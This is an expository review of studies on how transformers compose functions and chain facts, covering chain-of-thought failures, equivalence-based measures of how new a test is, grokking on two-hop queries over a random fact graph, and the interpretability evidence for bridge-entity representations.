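3. To write the first token of the answer, the decoder looks up the label on the first token of the example's output and picks the colour in the question with the same label, which is blue. It repeats this for each further token.

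To check this account, they replaced the outputs of selected heads with their average over many prompts, which removes whatever is specific to the current prompt. Removing either of the two heads that trace the example's output back to its symbols disrupted the position labels in the decoder. Keeping only these two heads in the encoder preserved the labels. However, removing any single head only slightly reduced the model's accuracy, because other heads do similar work.

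The researchers also swapped the positions of A and B at the point where the second stage begins, changing nothing else in the model. If the account is right, the head that picks the colours should now pick red where it had picked blue, and vice versa. It did, and random shuffles had no such systematic effect. The model's overall accuracy fell only from 94% to 76%, since two other heads also contribute to the output. This is good evidence that the position labels matter, but not that the researchers found everything the model uses.

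According to Tang and colleagues, the circuit applies one general rule for moving tokens around and doesn't represent what each function means. Simple classifiers trained on the model's internal states could not tell which function was in use, which supports this claim. It is plausible for this task, because the function's pattern is spread across the labels on several tokens and the model doesn't need to gather it in one place. But a simple classifier can miss information encoded in a more complicated form. The task also never feeds one function's output into another, so the circuit shows how a model applies a new rule to new objects rather than how it chains functions.

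A second model with three layers in each half, trained on functions with up to five arguments, reached 96% accuracy and had a similar circuit. The first model's rule works for any objects, but only if the function's name is in the second position. When Tang and colleagues wrote "S A B" instead of "A S B", the model's accuracy fell to chance.

### When written steps stop working

Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) focus mainly on this kind of failure in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, and argue that step-by-step answers mostly reproduce patterns from training. Their world consists of strings of letters and two functions. F1 moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet, and F2 moves the first letter of the string to the end. To apply F1 and then F2 to APPL, the model writes the intermediate string NCCY and then the answer, CCYN.

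Models were perfect on sequences they had trained on but almost always failed on new ones. The table shows how often the written step and the final answer were exactly right. F3 reverses the string.

| Trained sequences | Tested sequence | Written step | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 F1, F1 F2, F2 F1 | F2 F2 | 100% | 0.01% |
| F1 F2, F2 F1, F2 F2 | F1 F1 | 100% | 0.01% |
| F1 F2 | F2 F1 | 0% | 100% |
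| F2 F3, F3 F2, F2 F2 | F3 F3 | 100% | 9.19% |
| F2 F3 | F3 F2 | 0% | 0% |

In the third row, the model carried out the functions in the order it knew. It still got the right answer, because F1 and F2 give the same result in either order. The order does matter for F2 and F3, and in the last row the answers were wrong too.

The first row seems to contradict the account of why written steps help, because the model has written the correct intermediate string and only needs to apply F2, which it has practised. But both function names are still in the context, and whenever F2 came first in training, F1 came second. A model that learns "after F2, apply F1" makes no errors in training and fails on F2 F2.

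The 0.01% supports this explanation. For 26 of the 456,976 possible four-letter strings, including ANAN, applying F1 as the second step gives the same answer as applying F2. That is 0.006%, which rounds to 0.01%, so the model probably applied the wrong function every time.

This shortcut would not have worked in the experiments of Ramesh and colleagues. With 30 random sequences, each function appears about six times, usually with different neighbours. Its neighbours therefore don't reliably predict what comes next, so the models had to read each function's name. The two studies agree more than their titles suggest. Written steps let a model solve a composed query one lookup at a time, but it only learns to do so if the training sequences are varied enough.

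Zhao and colleagues also found that adding a tiny share of examples of the new sequence, about 0.015%, quickly fixed the failure. They regard this as a patch that slightly broadens the training data. We would also expect this result if the model could already compute both functions and only had to unlearn a false rule about their order.

### Changes of length and format

Models trained on strings of four letters got none right with two, three, five or six letters, and tended to write four letters anyway. Changing the number of steps also caused failure. Meta's LLaMA3-8B, fine-tuned on two-step sequences, scored 100% on two steps and 0% on one and three. But the training examples never varied the number of steps. Ramesh and colleagues kept the number of slots fixed by filling unused ones with the identity function, so their success with shorter sequences isn't evidence that their models could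 handle a different number of slots.

Some models do generalise to longer chains. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) describes a transformer that learned by trial and error to follow a chain from one element to the next, with rewards based on the final outcome. It trained on problems of one to four steps and generalised to problems of up to eleven. Each step was the same operation, so the model didn't also have to keep track of a list of functions.

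To test changes of format, Zhao and colleagues inserted, deleted or replaced tokens in the test questions. With 5% noise, accuracy fell from 100% to 32% for LLaMA3-8B and to 10% for Alibaba's Qwen3-14B. With 30% noise, both models scored about 1% or below. Part of this drop is hard to interpret. For example, if a meaningless token replaces a letter, the functions aren't defined on it, so it's unclear what a correct answer would be.

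Zhao and colleagues attribute all these failures to the distance between training and test data. They prove that the expected test loss is at most the training loss plus 2BΔ and a small sampling term, where B is the largest possible loss. Δ is the total variation distance, the biggest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any set of examples. But when a test contains only new sequences, Δ is always 1, so the bound is at least 2B, twice the largest possible loss. Δ is also 1 for the new sequences that Ramesh and colleagues' models handled almost perfectly, so the theorem, though correct, cannot be used to predict which new sequences a model will get right.

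### Whether the models were too small

In *Is chain-of-thought AI reasoning a mirage?*, the software engineer Sean Goedecke objected that the study's model, which he took to have about 600,000 parameters, is too small to support conclusions about reasoning models. A model of that size may learn sequences of operations but be unable to break them into parts. He also argued that the task is computation rather than reasoning, because it has a fixed procedure and never requires the model to choose between approaches or abandon a bad one.

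The second objection is a good one against the paper's title, but it matters less for function composition, because the experiments test whether models can carry out a fixed procedure. Zhao and colleagues partly answered the first objection in the version they published in July 2026. They trained models of 62,000 to 3 billion parameters from scratch and found similar failures at every size. They also fine-tuned two larger pretrained models, LLaMA3-8B and Qwen3-14B, which scored 8.5% and 0.01% respectively on a held-out combination.

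So size alone doesn't solve the problem. But these results don't show how well a large model would do if it worked through a problem in its ordinary way. The fine-tuning used about three million examples (24,000 steps of 128 each) of a very narrow task in a fixed format. Even a capable model could learn the same shortcut as a small one from that much repetition. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that they can't measure how far a test question is from the training data of commercial models, because that data isn't public.

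## When a held-out combination is really new

In practice, some new sequences of functions are much closer to the training data than others, although they are all equally far from it by the distance measure that Zhao and colleagues used. In the four-object world, f sends a to b, b to d, d to c and c back to a. Applying f four times returns every object to itself, so applying it five times gives the same result as applying it once. A model trained only on f(x) therefore already has a table of the right answers to the new five-step query.

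Shorter sequences can also give identical results. For all four objects, f(g(f(x))) equals g(g(x)), so a model with a merged table for "g, then g" can answer this three-step query without taking three steps. Pruthi and colleagues call such sequences composition equivalent. They argue that equivalences account for most of the success of direct answers on held-out combinations.

### Measuring how new a test is

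The shared-equivalence score is the proportion of test sequences that are equivalent to at least one training sequence. For example, f and g form eight three-step sequences, written here in the order the model applies them: fff, ffg, fgf, fgg, gff, gfg, ggf and ggg. Suppose the test set is gfg and ggf, and the other six are the training set. gfg gives the same outputs as fff, but ggf matches none of the training sequences, so the score is 1/2.

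Module coverage is about how often each function appears in each place. Pruthi and colleagues measure it with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and large when the test is full of things that were rare in training:

D = Σ P_test(t) · ln(P_test(t) / P_train(t)).

The position-wise version averages D over the positions. In the example, g comes first in two of the six training sequences but in both test sequences, so D for the first position is ln 3, or about 1.10. In the other two positions, f and g are equally common in both sets, so D is zero and the average is 0.37.

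The pairwise version compares adjacent pairs. "g, then f" makes up 2 of the 12 pairs in training and 2 of the 4 in the test, so it contributes ½ ln 3, or about 0.55. The other pairs in the test each make up a quarter of each set, so they contribute nothing.

Both measures become infinite if the test contains a placement or a pair that is missing from training. The pair-wise measure is therefore uninformative for two-step sequences, because a held-out combination is a missing pair.

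### Lookup tables and string functions

Pruthi and colleagues compared two sets of six functions. One set consists of random one-to-one lookup tables for the 26 letters, like those Ramesh and colleagues used. There are about 4 × 10²⁶ such tables, so two different sequences of functions almost never give the same overall mapping, and no pair did in a check on 1,000 strings.

The other set consists of string operations: sort the letters, keep only the vowels, return the most frequent letter, move each letter one place along the alphabet, join two strings, and join two strings without repeats. Different combinations of these often give the same result. For example, sorting a string doesn't change which letter is most frequent.

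No sequence used a function twice, so there were 30 sequences of two functions and 720 of six. The models were trained on a random 80% of the sequences and tested on the rest. In the padded version, identity functions extended each sequence to seven slots. In cross-length tests, the number of non-identity functions differed between training and test.

| Functions | Test | Direct answers | Step-by-step answers |
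|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup tables, unpadded | Same length, 2 to 6 | 0% | Nearly perfect |
| Lookup tables, padded | Same length | Nearly perfect | Nearly perfect |
| String functions, unpadded | Same length | Partly successful, best at 4 to 6 | Nearly perfect |
| String functions, padded | Same length | Nearly perfect | Nearly perfect |
| Lookup tables | Other lengths | Failed | Good only near the trained length |
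| String functions | Other lengths | Good only near the trained length | Good only near the trained length |

A larger model with 12 layers showed the same trends as the main one with three.

Padding made such a difference because it creates equivalent sequences. A sequence of six functions and one identity has seven versions, which differ only in the position of the identity. When 80% of all sequences are used for training, an average of 4.8 of a test sequence's six equivalents are among them. In a separate experiment, direct models needed four or five versions in the training data before they could handle the others.

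The researchers then directly varied the share of test sequences that had an equivalent in training, using six-step sequences of string functions. Accuracy was 0.4% when none did, 10% when half did, 45% when 70% did and 78% when all did. This rise is not proportional. If a test sequence needed only a trained equivalent, accuracy should have been about 39% when half had one. Pruthi and colleagues point out that some groups of equivalent sequences are very small and that many equivalences hold only for some inputs.

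Gaps in module coverage are also a possible confound. One group mostly ends with a join followed by the letter shift, and another with two joins in a row, so withholding a whole group can also withhold an ending. Accuracy also rose with sharing in padded lookup tables, which should suffer less from this problem.

### How much agreement counts

These results depend on when two sequences count as equivalent. Pruthi and colleagues linked two sequences if they agreed on more than 1% of 1,000 random inputs, and grouped all sequences that were linked directly or through others. This is a strict standard for novelty. In the four-object example, ggf agrees with the training sequence ffg on a and d, half of the inputs. With a 1% threshold, ggf would no longer count as new, and the score would rise from 1/2 to 1.

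The researchers repeated the experiment with other thresholds:

| Agreement needed to count as equivalent | Accuracy, none shared | Accuracy, all shared |
|---|---|---|
| More than 1% | 4% | 70% |
| More than 25% | 8% | 73% |
| More than 50% | 28% | 84% |
| More than 75% | 68% | 88% |
| More than 95% | 84% | 91% |

A lenient experimenter who counted only near-perfect agreement would report 84% accuracy on "new" sequences, while a strict one would report 4%.

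The middle column also allows a rough check of whether the direct models were imitating one trained sequence at a time. In the 25% row, no test sequence agrees with any training sequence on more than 25% of inputs, so a model that treated each test sequence as the most similar training sequence could score at most about 25%. Actual accuracy is below the corresponding limit in every row except the top one, where it is 4% against a limit of 1%. These figures are consistent with imitation but don't prove it.

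### Uneven practice

To shift module coverage, Pruthi and colleagues favoured half of the functions at each position in training and the other half in the test. At the strongest setting, a favoured function had 220 times the weight of the others. Accuracy fell steadily as the training and test distributions at each position diverged, for both direct and step-by-step answers, and it fell faster with string functions. Weighting pairs of functions unevenly reduced accuracy less. With lookup tables, accuracy held up until some pairs were missing from training.

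Part of the decline could have come from less varied training data, because the strongest bias reduced the number of distinct training sequences from 360 to 50. The researchers therefore trained other models on equally few sequences without the bias. For string functions, the effect of coverage shrank but remained significant. For lookup tables, the loss of variety made almost no difference.

Coverage also helps explain why step-by-step models struggled with compositions of other lengths. A model trained on six real functions and one identity has seen the identity in any given slot one time in seven. In a test with two real functions, the identity appears there five times in seven, so the position-wise divergence between training and test is about 0.84.

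Equivalences can also harm step-by-step models. With string functions, these models got the final answer right more often than the whole written solution, so some correct answers followed incorrect steps. With lookup tables, the two scores were identical. Zhao and colleagues also saw a model apply two functions in the wrong order and still get the right answer.

### Checks on pretrained models

Pruthi and colleagues repeated the string-function experiment with Gemma 3-1B, a small Google model, and accuracy again rose with shared equivalences. They also fine-tuned Llama 3-8B to predict the output of real programs from LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark that contains several people's solutions to each problem. These solutions compute the same function in different ways.

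One experiment used nine problems with six programs each. The fine-tuning data included four of the six programs for none, five or all nine of the problems. Test accuracy improved substantially on problems with programs in the fine-tuning data, and only slightly on the others. Replacing the function names with random strings didn't change the pattern.

This test is much less controlled. The programs differ in length, order and libraries, and the researchers don't claim that equivalence is the only cause of the improvement. The model improved on a few problems even when none of their programs were in the training data. It may also have learned a problem's function from the inputs and outputs during fine-tuning, regardless of which program came with them. The result shows that equivalent programs help, but it doesn't show that the model can't execute an unfamiliar one.

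### What this changes about earlier results

Ramesh and colleagues reported limited but not near-zero accuracy for direct answers on lookup tables. Pruthi and colleagues think this is because the scores covered trained and new sequences together, and because padding made some sequences equivalent. The scoring explanation is plausible, since a model that had learned 2,000 of the 3,125 sequences and got all others wrong would average 64%. The padding explanation works only for the version with the same tables in every slot, because equivalent sequences should be very rare when each slot has its own tables.

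One of the earlier successes is harder to explain as reuse of known functions. Direct answers generalised when one function was a lookup table and the other rearranged the string. The order of the two doesn't matter, but each new pairing of a table with a rearrangement is still a new end-to-end function. Unless the test sequences were just trained pairings in the opposite order, the models computed functions they had never seen, so it is too strong to say that direct models can only reuse known ones. The failures are specific to tasks in which one lookup needs the result of another.

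Older benchmarks with string functions are also open to question. PCFG SET, for example, includes "reverse", which cancels itself when applied twice. Some of the transformer's 72% accuracy on new pairs of functions may come from equivalences, but we can't tell how much without computing the score.

### Whether "unseen" should mean a new function

Pruthi and colleagues propose that a sequence should count as unseen only if its end-to-end function differs from that of every training sequence. This standard is sensible for their lookup tables, where it stops padding from making a test easier than it looks, but it gives odd results in small worlds. There are only 24 one-to-one functions on four objects, and sequences of f and g with up to six steps produce all of them. After training on those, no sequence would count as unseen, even one with 100 steps, though a model would still have to work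 out which of the 24 functions those 100 steps compute.

Liu, Ash and colleagues studied tasks of this kind in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (2022). Their models read 100 actions, such as reorderings of five objects, and had to track the resulting state. Five objects have only 120 possible orders, so the end-to-end functions were hardly new. But the models were trained on at most a million sequences, a tiny fraction of those possible, so they couldn't have memorised the answers. For every task, the best of 20 training runs produced a model with at most 16 layers that was more than 99% accurate on new sequences.

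A transformer can combine a sequence of actions by merging neighbouring actions into pairs, then merging the pairs, and so on, which takes about seven rounds for 100 actions. *Sequential Group Composition* (Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) shows that, in a related task, a two-layer network needs a width that grows exponentially with the number of steps. Deeper networks can merge neighbours, so they need only about log k layers for k steps.

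These models were trained differently from the ones that scored zero on lookup tables. Liu, Ash and colleagues gave their models the correct state after every action as a training target, while Pruthi and colleagues gave their direct models only the final output. When Liu, Ash and colleagues hid more of the intermediate states, transformers sometimes failed to find good solutions for the five-object task, though a recurrent network still found them. This supports Ramesh and colleagues' suggestion that direct composition fails because of what the model learns from, rather than because it has too few layers.

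Using an equivalence can be a legitimate way to compose functions. A model that ignores an identity function is handling it correctly, because the identity leaves its input unchanged. Merging neighbouring functions is composition in a different order. Liu, Ash and colleagues call such solutions "perfectly valid", although they use the word "shortcut" for any method with far fewer layers than steps. By contrast, treating two sequences as equivalent when they agree on only 60% of inputs fails on the other 40%.

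A valid method can still fail if the model has learned only part of it. To decide whether a string has an odd number of 1s, a model can count them and then check whether the count is odd. Liu, Ash and colleagues found that accuracy dropped on counts that were rare in training and on longer strings.

Models can also combine a rule of thumb with real composition. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) found that some language models use parity to rule out certain final arrangements and then merge neighbouring steps to find the right one. Parity is whether a reordering takes an odd or even number of swaps. In the four-object world f is odd and g is even, so counting the f's in a sequence rules out 12 of the 24 functions. Accuracy alone doesn't distinguish these methods. A better test changes the inputs, the lengths or the mix of functions so that the suspected rule gives the wrong answer.

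### Equivalent pieces of a query

*Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures* (Chang, Park and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar term for something quite different. In the four-object world, f(a) and g(d) are both b, so "a, f" and "d, g" lead to the same answer whichever function comes next. If training shows that both give d when f comes next, the model can take the known answer to "a, f, g", which is c, and use it for the unseen query "d, g, g".

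Chang and colleagues call such pieces functionally equivalent. Their "coverage" is the set of queries that a model can reach from its training queries by swapping equivalent pieces, so it differs from module coverage. Functional equivalence holds between parts of individual inputs that share a bridge entity, and recognising it amounts to discovering the intermediate step. The equivalences of Pruthi and colleagues, which hold between whole sequences of functions, let a model avoid that step.

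To study this without other regularities, Chang and colleagues used random functions with two inputs. Each query has three objects, and its answer is f₂(f₁(x₁, x₂), x₃). They kept 30% of each function's input pairs out of training. On queries that needed one of those pairs, the accuracy of models trained on 50 objects stayed at chance, 1 in 50, however long they trained.

On the other queries, success depended on how much evidence supported the swaps. A single shared context can be misleading, because two different bridge entities give the same output by chance about one time in 50. With 5,000 training examples, swaps supported by just one shared context were already enough to reach every test query, but models needed about 20,000 examples to answer them all correctly. With 10,000 examples, models learned queries with more shared contexts much sooner than those with fewer.

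Chang and colleagues also proved how the data requirement grows. If a learner needs m shared contexts before it accepts a swap, it needs on the order of

n^(2.5 − 0.5/m)

examples for n objects, ignoring logarithmic factors. A rough count shows where this comes from. N random examples cover a fraction N/n³ of all queries, so two pieces share about n·(N/n³)² = N²/n⁵ contexts. When this number is small, the chance that they share m contexts is roughly (N²/n⁵)^m. About n pieces lead to each bridge entity, and each needs at least one such partner, so n·(N²/n⁵)^m has to be at least about 1. Solving for N gives the formula.

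The measured exponent was 2.26, close to the 2.25 that the formula gives for m = 2. Doubling the number of objects therefore requires almost five times as much data. The exponent stayed about the same from 68 million to 1.5 billion parameters, so data requirements grew about as fast for larger models. Writing out the steps lowered the exponent for three-step queries from 2.58 to 1.76.

Pieces with the same bridge entity produced similar internal states in the models, and more evidence made these states more similar. The states don't necessarily resemble the bridge entity's own token, so a method that reads internal states as if they were outputs, like the one Khandelwal and Pavlick used, could miss an intermediate result that is there.

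Swapping fails when the answer depends on the same input in two ways. In "Who employed Ana's mother when Ana was born?", Ana determines both the mother and the date, so two people with the same mother are no longer interchangeable. On a random task with this structure, a model reached 96% accuracy only after 36,000 passes over nearly all possible examples. Even then, it had a separate internal state for each combination of bridge entity and repeated input, rather than one shared state for each bridge entity. Writing out the steps improved accuracy but did not solve the problem.

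This account also suggests a different reading of the zeros that Pruthi and colleagues reported. In a query that composes two lookup tables, the letter and the first table form a piece, and the second table is its context. With six tables and no table used twice in a query, at most three trained contexts can show that a piece from a held-out query is equivalent to another piece. One is enough in principle, because the tables are one-to-one and a single match therefore proves that two pieces lead to the same letter. The training data can therefore determine the held-out answers, but there is little evidence for each swap.

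Chang and colleagues' models learned slowly from little evidence, and trained for up to 50,000 passes over 10,000 examples. Pruthi and colleagues' models trained for 100 to 200 passes over 100,000 examples, which is at least 25 times less training in total. Their zero scores therefore don't rule out that direct models would generalise with more training.

### New functions from enough variety

In *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025) reach a more optimistic conclusion. Their definition requires every combination of modules to produce a different function, so each held-out task passes the test that Pruthi and colleagues propose. Plain feed-forward networks still generalised to such tasks once the networks were large enough and had trained on enough combinations. With 16 modules and up to three per task, the networks explained 95 to 100% of the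 variance in the correct outputs, whether the task description was a code, an instruction in words or a set of examples. The number of training tasks they needed grew more slowly than the number of possible tasks.

Coverage mattered here too, since performance suffered if a module was missing from training or if some modules appeared only with each other. Having a few very rare modules also hurt performance, but having a few very common ones did not. The KL divergence has the same asymmetry, since it grows most when something common in the test was rare in training.

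The two studies probably reach different conclusions mainly because "composing" means something different in each. In Redhardt and colleagues' study, each module is a matrix, and a task applies the sum of several modules to the input. Since (A + B)x = Ax + Bx, a network can compute each module's contribution without using another module's output, and there is no bridge entity. A lookup table combined with a rearrangement has the same advantage. Redhardt and colleagues' measure also gives credit for nearly correct numbers, unlike exact match.

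*Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen* (Gray, 2026) provides some evidence from operations that do depend on each other. A small transformer had to infer two operations on whole numbers, such as AND and XOR, from an example and then apply them in turn to another number. Gray withheld one of the 49 ordered pairs of operations at a time. The model did better on the withheld pair than methods that predict from similar training examples, and removing the written steps roughly halved its accuracy. But the operations are closely related. NAND, for instance, is AND with every bit flipped, so a withheld pair may agree with trained pairs on many inputs.

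## Two-step queries over a random graph of facts

In the experiments with lookup tables, a query applies each function to a whole string, so one training text uses several facts. In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) built a world in which each query uses exactly two facts. This lets an experimenter keep individual facts out of all composed queries, and several later studies have reused the design.

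The world has 2,000 objects and 200 functions, which the papers call entities and relations. Each object has values for only 20 of the functions, just as a person may have an employer but no spouse, and each value is another object chosen at random. This makes 2,000 × 20 = 40,000 single-step facts. The facts form a graph in which each fact is an arrow from one object to another, and a two-step query follows two arrows in a row.

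Wang and colleagues trained models on all 40,000 facts individually, plus a random sample of two-step queries. The 5% of facts that never appeared in these queries were isolated facts, and the other 38,000 were composed facts. The main setting included 7.2 two-step queries per composed fact, or 273,600 in total. About 722,000 such queries are possible, because each composed fact leads to an object with about 19 composed facts of its own, so more than 60% were left for testing held-out combinations.

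The held-out queries use new chains of facts, but their sequences of functions mostly appear in training. Each of the 40,000 ordered pairs of functions appears in about seven training queries on average. But a merged table for "f, then g" would not help much, because its entries are random and the trained ones can't be used to predict the others.

The model was an eight-layer transformer with the architecture of OpenAI's GPT-2, trained from scratch. It had to answer directly, and the training loss covered only its prediction of the answer.

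### Generalisation long after memorisation

After about 14,000 training steps, each on a batch of 512 examples, the model got more than 99% of the training set right. Its accuracy on held-out combinations had not exceeded 9.2% by then. That accuracy kept rising with further training and was almost perfect after roughly 50 times as many steps. The model needed about 23 passes over the data to fit the training set and more than 1,000 to generalise fully.

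Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) first described this kind of delay in *Grokking*. In some cases, a model trained on a small algorithmic data set went from chance to perfect accuracy on new examples well after it had overfitted.

In the random graph, the delay depended on the number of two-step queries per composed fact. With 18 per fact, the model reached 96.7% on held-out combinations before it had finished fitting the training set, although that ratio leaves only about 5% of the possible queries for testing. Adding objects at a fixed ratio enlarged the training set but didn't shorten the delay, measured in passes over the data. Earlier explanations of grokking had treated the amount of data as the deciding factor.

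Wang and colleagues explain both results by how much the model has to store. In the main setting, a model that memorises everything needs 40,000 + 273,600 = 313,600 entries, while a model that stores two copies of the facts and composes them needs at most 80,000. Raising the ratio to 18 increases the first number to 724,000 and leaves the second unchanged. Adding objects increases both in proportion. Training also included weight decay, which shrinks the parameters slightly at each step and tends to favour solutions that need less storage. Stronger weight decay shortened the delay, as expected under this explanation.

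Accuracy on queries made from two isolated facts was still zero after 2 million steps, and changing the ratio, the number of objects or the size of the model didn't help.

Activation patching suggests why. Wang and colleagues changed the first function in a query, took the model's internal state at that position in layer 5, and inserted it into the run on the original query. This had little effect on the answer before grokking and a much larger one afterwards, even though the bridge entity was readable from that state throughout. The model therefore mainly learned the second step during the delay, and it carries out that step in its upper layers. No training query used an isolated fact as its second step, so those layers have no copy of it, as in the two-copy account.

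### Comparisons work with isolated facts

The same kind of model had no such difficulty with comparisons. In this task, Wang and colleagues gave 1,000 objects a value for each of 20 attributes, such as age, and made 10% of these facts isolated. A query names an attribute and two objects, and the model has to answer whether, for example, the first object is younger than, older than or the same age as the second. The model again generalised only after a long delay, but this time it also answered queries about isolated facts correctly.

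As in Hahn and Goyal's missing link task, the model can do both lookups at the same time. It does them in the lower layers and compares the values in the upper ones, so it needs only one copy of each fact.

In a harder version, the training set left out the isolated facts but included some comparisons from which the model could infer them. The model answered 99.3% of new comparisons correctly, compared with a third for guessing. It also gave most of the missing values correctly when tested on them directly, so a model can learn single-step facts that no training text states.

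### Four kinds of two-step query

Wang and colleagues tested queries with two composed facts and queries with two isolated facts, but not queries with one of each. Ye, Yao and colleagues (2025) added these mixed queries in *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?*, using the same graph size, ratio and model design. The table shows the four types in the four-object world, where f(a) = b and g(b) = c are the isolated facts. In the paper's labels, I stands for a composed fact and O for an isolated one.

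| Type | First step | Second step | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| II | Composed | Composed | f(f(b)): f(b) = d, f(d) = c | Learned after a delay |
| OI | Isolated | Composed | f(f(a)): f(a) = b, f(b) = d | Learned after a longer delay |
| IO | Composed | Isolated | f(g(a)): g(a) = a, f(a) = b | Never learned |
| OO | Isolated | Isolated | g(f(a)): f(a) = b, g(b) = c | Never learned |

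Training went through three phases. The model first memorised the facts and the training queries. It then began to answer held-out combinations of composed facts, as in the earlier study. Much later, in some cases after weeks of training, it also learned to answer queries whose first step was an isolated fact. This doesn't contradict Wang and colleagues, because the second step in their isolated-fact queries was always an isolated fact too.

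In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) independently found the same order of success and the same two failures. In *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers*, Venuto and Venuto (2026) saw the failure with two isolated facts in a world of only 200 objects and 20 functions, but it disappeared when they changed how the training text presented single-step facts. Ye and colleagues also trained Alibaba's much larger Qwen2.5-1.5B, which reached all three phases, though its accuracy in the third fluctuated considerably.

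The third phase doesn't always appear. Johnston and colleagues' models never answered direct questions whose first-step fact hadn't appeared as a first step in training. Too little training probably isn't the reason, since their runs typically lasted about 10 million steps. Limited storage capacity may be part of the reason. At two bits per parameter, the model that Ye and colleagues used could store more than 100 times the information in two copies of its 40,000 facts, while Johnston and colleagues deliberately worked near their models' storage limit. But the two studies differ in too many other ways to confirm this explanation.

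The failure on isolated second steps occurs only when the model answers directly. In *Compositional Generalization from Learned Skills via CoT Training*, Yao, Ren and colleagues (2025) used a world of the same size and the same model design, but trained the model to write the bridge entity before the answer. The model then composed pairs of isolated facts almost perfectly.

### What the training set has to contain

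To find out what each phase depends on, Ye and colleagues removed parts of the training set, first taking out all single-step facts and keeping only the two-step queries. The model still learned to answer held-out combinations, but later than when the training set also included the composed facts on their own. So a model can learn to compose f and g without training on f(a) = b, much as Chang and colleagues' models did when trained only on complete queries.

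The next experiment kept certain facts out of the second step while leaving them in the first. If g(b) = c is one of these facts, the model trains on queries that start with g(b), but never on one that reaches b and then applies g. The model consistently failed on test queries that needed such a fact in the second step, but its accuracy on all other queries was unaffected. Adding the single-step facts back didn't change this. Among facts that did appear in the second step, the model learned to use the more frequent ones earlier. In the main setting, each composed fact appears in the second step about seven times on average.

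The model learned to use isolated facts as the first step of a query when they made up 20% of all facts, but not when they made up 50% or 70%. It also failed to learn this when the training set contained the isolated facts and the two-step queries but none of the composed facts on their own.

Ye and colleagues explain this by the order of the text. The fact f(a) = b appears as "a f b", and the query g(f(a)) as "a f g". A transformer of this type can only use earlier tokens, so its internal state at f is the same in both. Single-step training moves that state towards one from which the model can output b. Many facts used in compositions also lead to b, and the upper layers have learned to apply g to the states those facts produce. With enough training, the state for the isolated fact becomes similar to those states, so the upper layers can apply g to it too.

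The model correctly answers a query it was not trained on, and it does so through the right bridge entity. They call this success illusory because the model uses a representation shaped by other facts, but that seems too harsh. The more important limitation is that the method stops working when too many of the facts are isolated.

Chang and colleagues' account of swapping equivalent pieces predicts the same pattern. In the single-step facts, "a, f" has the same value as other pieces that lead to b, so the model can treat them as interchangeable. But if no training query reaches b and then applies g, the model has no known answer to carry over. A second copy of the facts and a table of answers for groups of interchangeable pieces may be two descriptions of the same thing.

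All of these results come from models trained only on the answers. Zhang and Chen (2026) point out in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training* that language models train on every token, including many that the preceding text doesn't determine. After "a f", for example, the next token could be any function that applies to b. They built a modified transformer that, when trained only on the answers, correctly answered almost all queries involving isolated facts. When it was trained on every token, its accuracy on those queries rose and then fell. A standard eight-layer transformer stayed at or below 1.2% on them under both kinds of training.

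### Moving a bridge entity between queries

Ordinary activation patching can show that an internal state affects the answer, but not what the state represents. Ye and colleagues therefore used a method they call cross-query semantic patching, in which they predicted a specific new answer for each patch.

For example, the source query might be g(f(a)), with bridge entity b and answer c, and the target query f(f(d)), with bridge entity c and answer a. The researchers copy the internal state at the first function's position from the source into the target. If that state stands for b, the model should apply the target's second function to b and answer f(b) = d. Neither original query has d as its answer, so the model can't produce d by repeating one of the original answers.

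A patch counted as successful only if the model gave exactly the predicted answer. The success rate was close to zero during memorisation. In the two later phases, patches worked mainly at the position of the first function and in the middle layers. They worked for bridge entities reached through composed facts and, in the third phase, also for those reached through isolated facts. This is good evidence that the model has a reusable representation of the bridge entity and that its second step depends on that representation.

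### Why a readable bridge entity is weak evidence

A simpler and more common test is to check whether the bridge entity can be read from an internal state. Ye and colleagues treated the state at layer 5 as if it were the model's output, as Khandelwal and Pavlick did with pretrained models. The table shows how often this gave the correct bridge entity.

| Fact used for the first step | Memorisation | Held-out combinations learned | Isolated first steps learned |
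|---|---|---|---|
| Composed | 92.1% | 98.8% | 99.9% |
| Isolated | 67.7% | 81.3% | 99.8% |

For composed facts, the bridge entity was readable 92.1% of the time before the model could answer held-out combinations. The increase to 98.8% is far too small to account for the model's improvement on those combinations. The high starting value is expected, because training on "a f b" directly rewards a state at f that yields b. Reading b from that state confirms that the model can look up f(a), but not that the upper layers use the result to look up g(b).

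The evidence is less clear for isolated facts. Ye and colleagues report no significant gap between isolated and composed facts in the second phase, when the model could not yet use isolated facts as first steps. The table's measure, however, shows a gap of 17.5 percentage points. Their other method inserts the state into a random query and lets the remaining layers process it. It recovered the bridge entity 98.6% of the time for isolated facts and 99.9% for composed ones, so the gap almost disappears.

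A model can also compose without a readable bridge entity. In another experiment, Ye and colleagues kept the isolated facts and the two-step queries but removed the examples that stated the composed facts on their own. Early in training, the model could supply some of the missing facts, so the bridge entity was readable in those cases. This ability then declined while accuracy on held-out combinations continued to rise. When they removed only some of the composed facts, the model began to recover the missing ones at about the same time as it began to generalise. The remaining facts probably kept the bridge entities readable.

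Similarly, Johnston and colleagues trained classifiers to find the bridge entity in their models' internal states but failed, even though the models' capacity and pattern of successes and failures both fitted the two-copy account.

The same mismatch occurs in other tasks. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) found that three properties of a sequence could be read from models that process nested brackets, including how deeply the current bracket is nested. Removing the depth information had almost no effect on performance, and only one of the three properties mattered. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found mismatches in both directions in image models that count objects. The count could be decoded from some states that no longer affected the answer, while other states affected the answer although classifiers could recover little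 from them.

### How the bridge representations come together

Ye and colleagues compared the states that different facts produce when they lead to b, rather than asking whether b is readable. They used cosine similarity, which measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction. These states were scattered during memorisation. States from composed facts then formed tight clusters as the model learned held-out combinations. States from isolated facts joined the clusters later, as the model learned to use those facts as first steps.

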